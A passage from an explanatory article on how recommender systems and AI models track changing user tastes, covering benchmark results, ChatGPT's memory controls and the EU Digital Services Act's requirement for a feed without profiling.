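A person who chose the same kinds of thing throughout scores near 0, and one whose later choices lie at right angles to the earlier ones scores 1. Every system tested did worse as this score rose, though AtomRec's lead over MemRec grew. In a separate test on Amazon books, a version that added notes but never revised old ones scored about 2.6% lower on average, so the revisions helped a little.

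The score measures change in what people chose, so people with broad tastes may look changeable because their early and late choices happen to differ. They would be hard to predict even if nothing about them had changed. More tellingly, Hu and colleagues themselves report that AtomRec may put too much weight on long-standing preferences and give too low a rank to the short-term or exploratory choices that begin a new taste.

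*Know Me, Respond to Me*, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), tests conversation more directly. It uses more than 180 histories of simulated users talking to an assistant, each up to 60 sessions long, in which the users' circumstances and preferences change. The assistant had to choose the reply that best fitted the user at that point. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, were right about half the time overall. The figure is better used as a baseline than as a guide to current assistants, because models have improved a great deal since then and the questions covered more than changed preferences.

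Users can inspect some of what an assistant remembers. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that people could read and delete one at a time, and they could also turn memory off. But ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, and the list didn't show everything it used from them. To remove a fact completely, a user had to delete both the saved memory and the conversation where they mentioned it. An outdated preference could therefore remain in use after the user thought they had deleted it.

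An assistant has an advantage over a video feed because it can ask users questions. If someone who has always booked vegetarian restaurants requests a steakhouse, the assistant can ask whether they've changed their diet or are booking for a friend. Maya could also give it a standing instruction, such as to include one jazz record a week until the end of the year, whatever she says about the first few. This would help her only if the assistant kept to the plan even when she reacted badly to the records.

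### A feed without a profile

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their preferences and interests. A service is very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as very large. The Act also requires platforms with several options to let users switch easily between them in the same place where they see the recommendations.

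An Amsterdam court ruled on what that involves in October 2025, when it ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram easy to reach and to keep the user's choice. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it failed, and said it would appeal. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had sued because people who chose that feed could find themselves back in the personalised one after they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The Commission has also included the issue in its investigation of the shopping site Temu, opened in October 2024. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches.

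An unprofiled feed can't be out of date or mistaken about a person's tastes, because it doesn't estimate them. But it suits the person less well, as popular songs did in Spotify's playlist experiment. The law also doesn't require the unprofiled option to introduce people to anything new. If a platform complies by showing the latest posts from accounts a person already follows, Maya will see a lot of folk. A feed of whatever is popular might include some jazz, but seldom enough for her to reach the tenth record.
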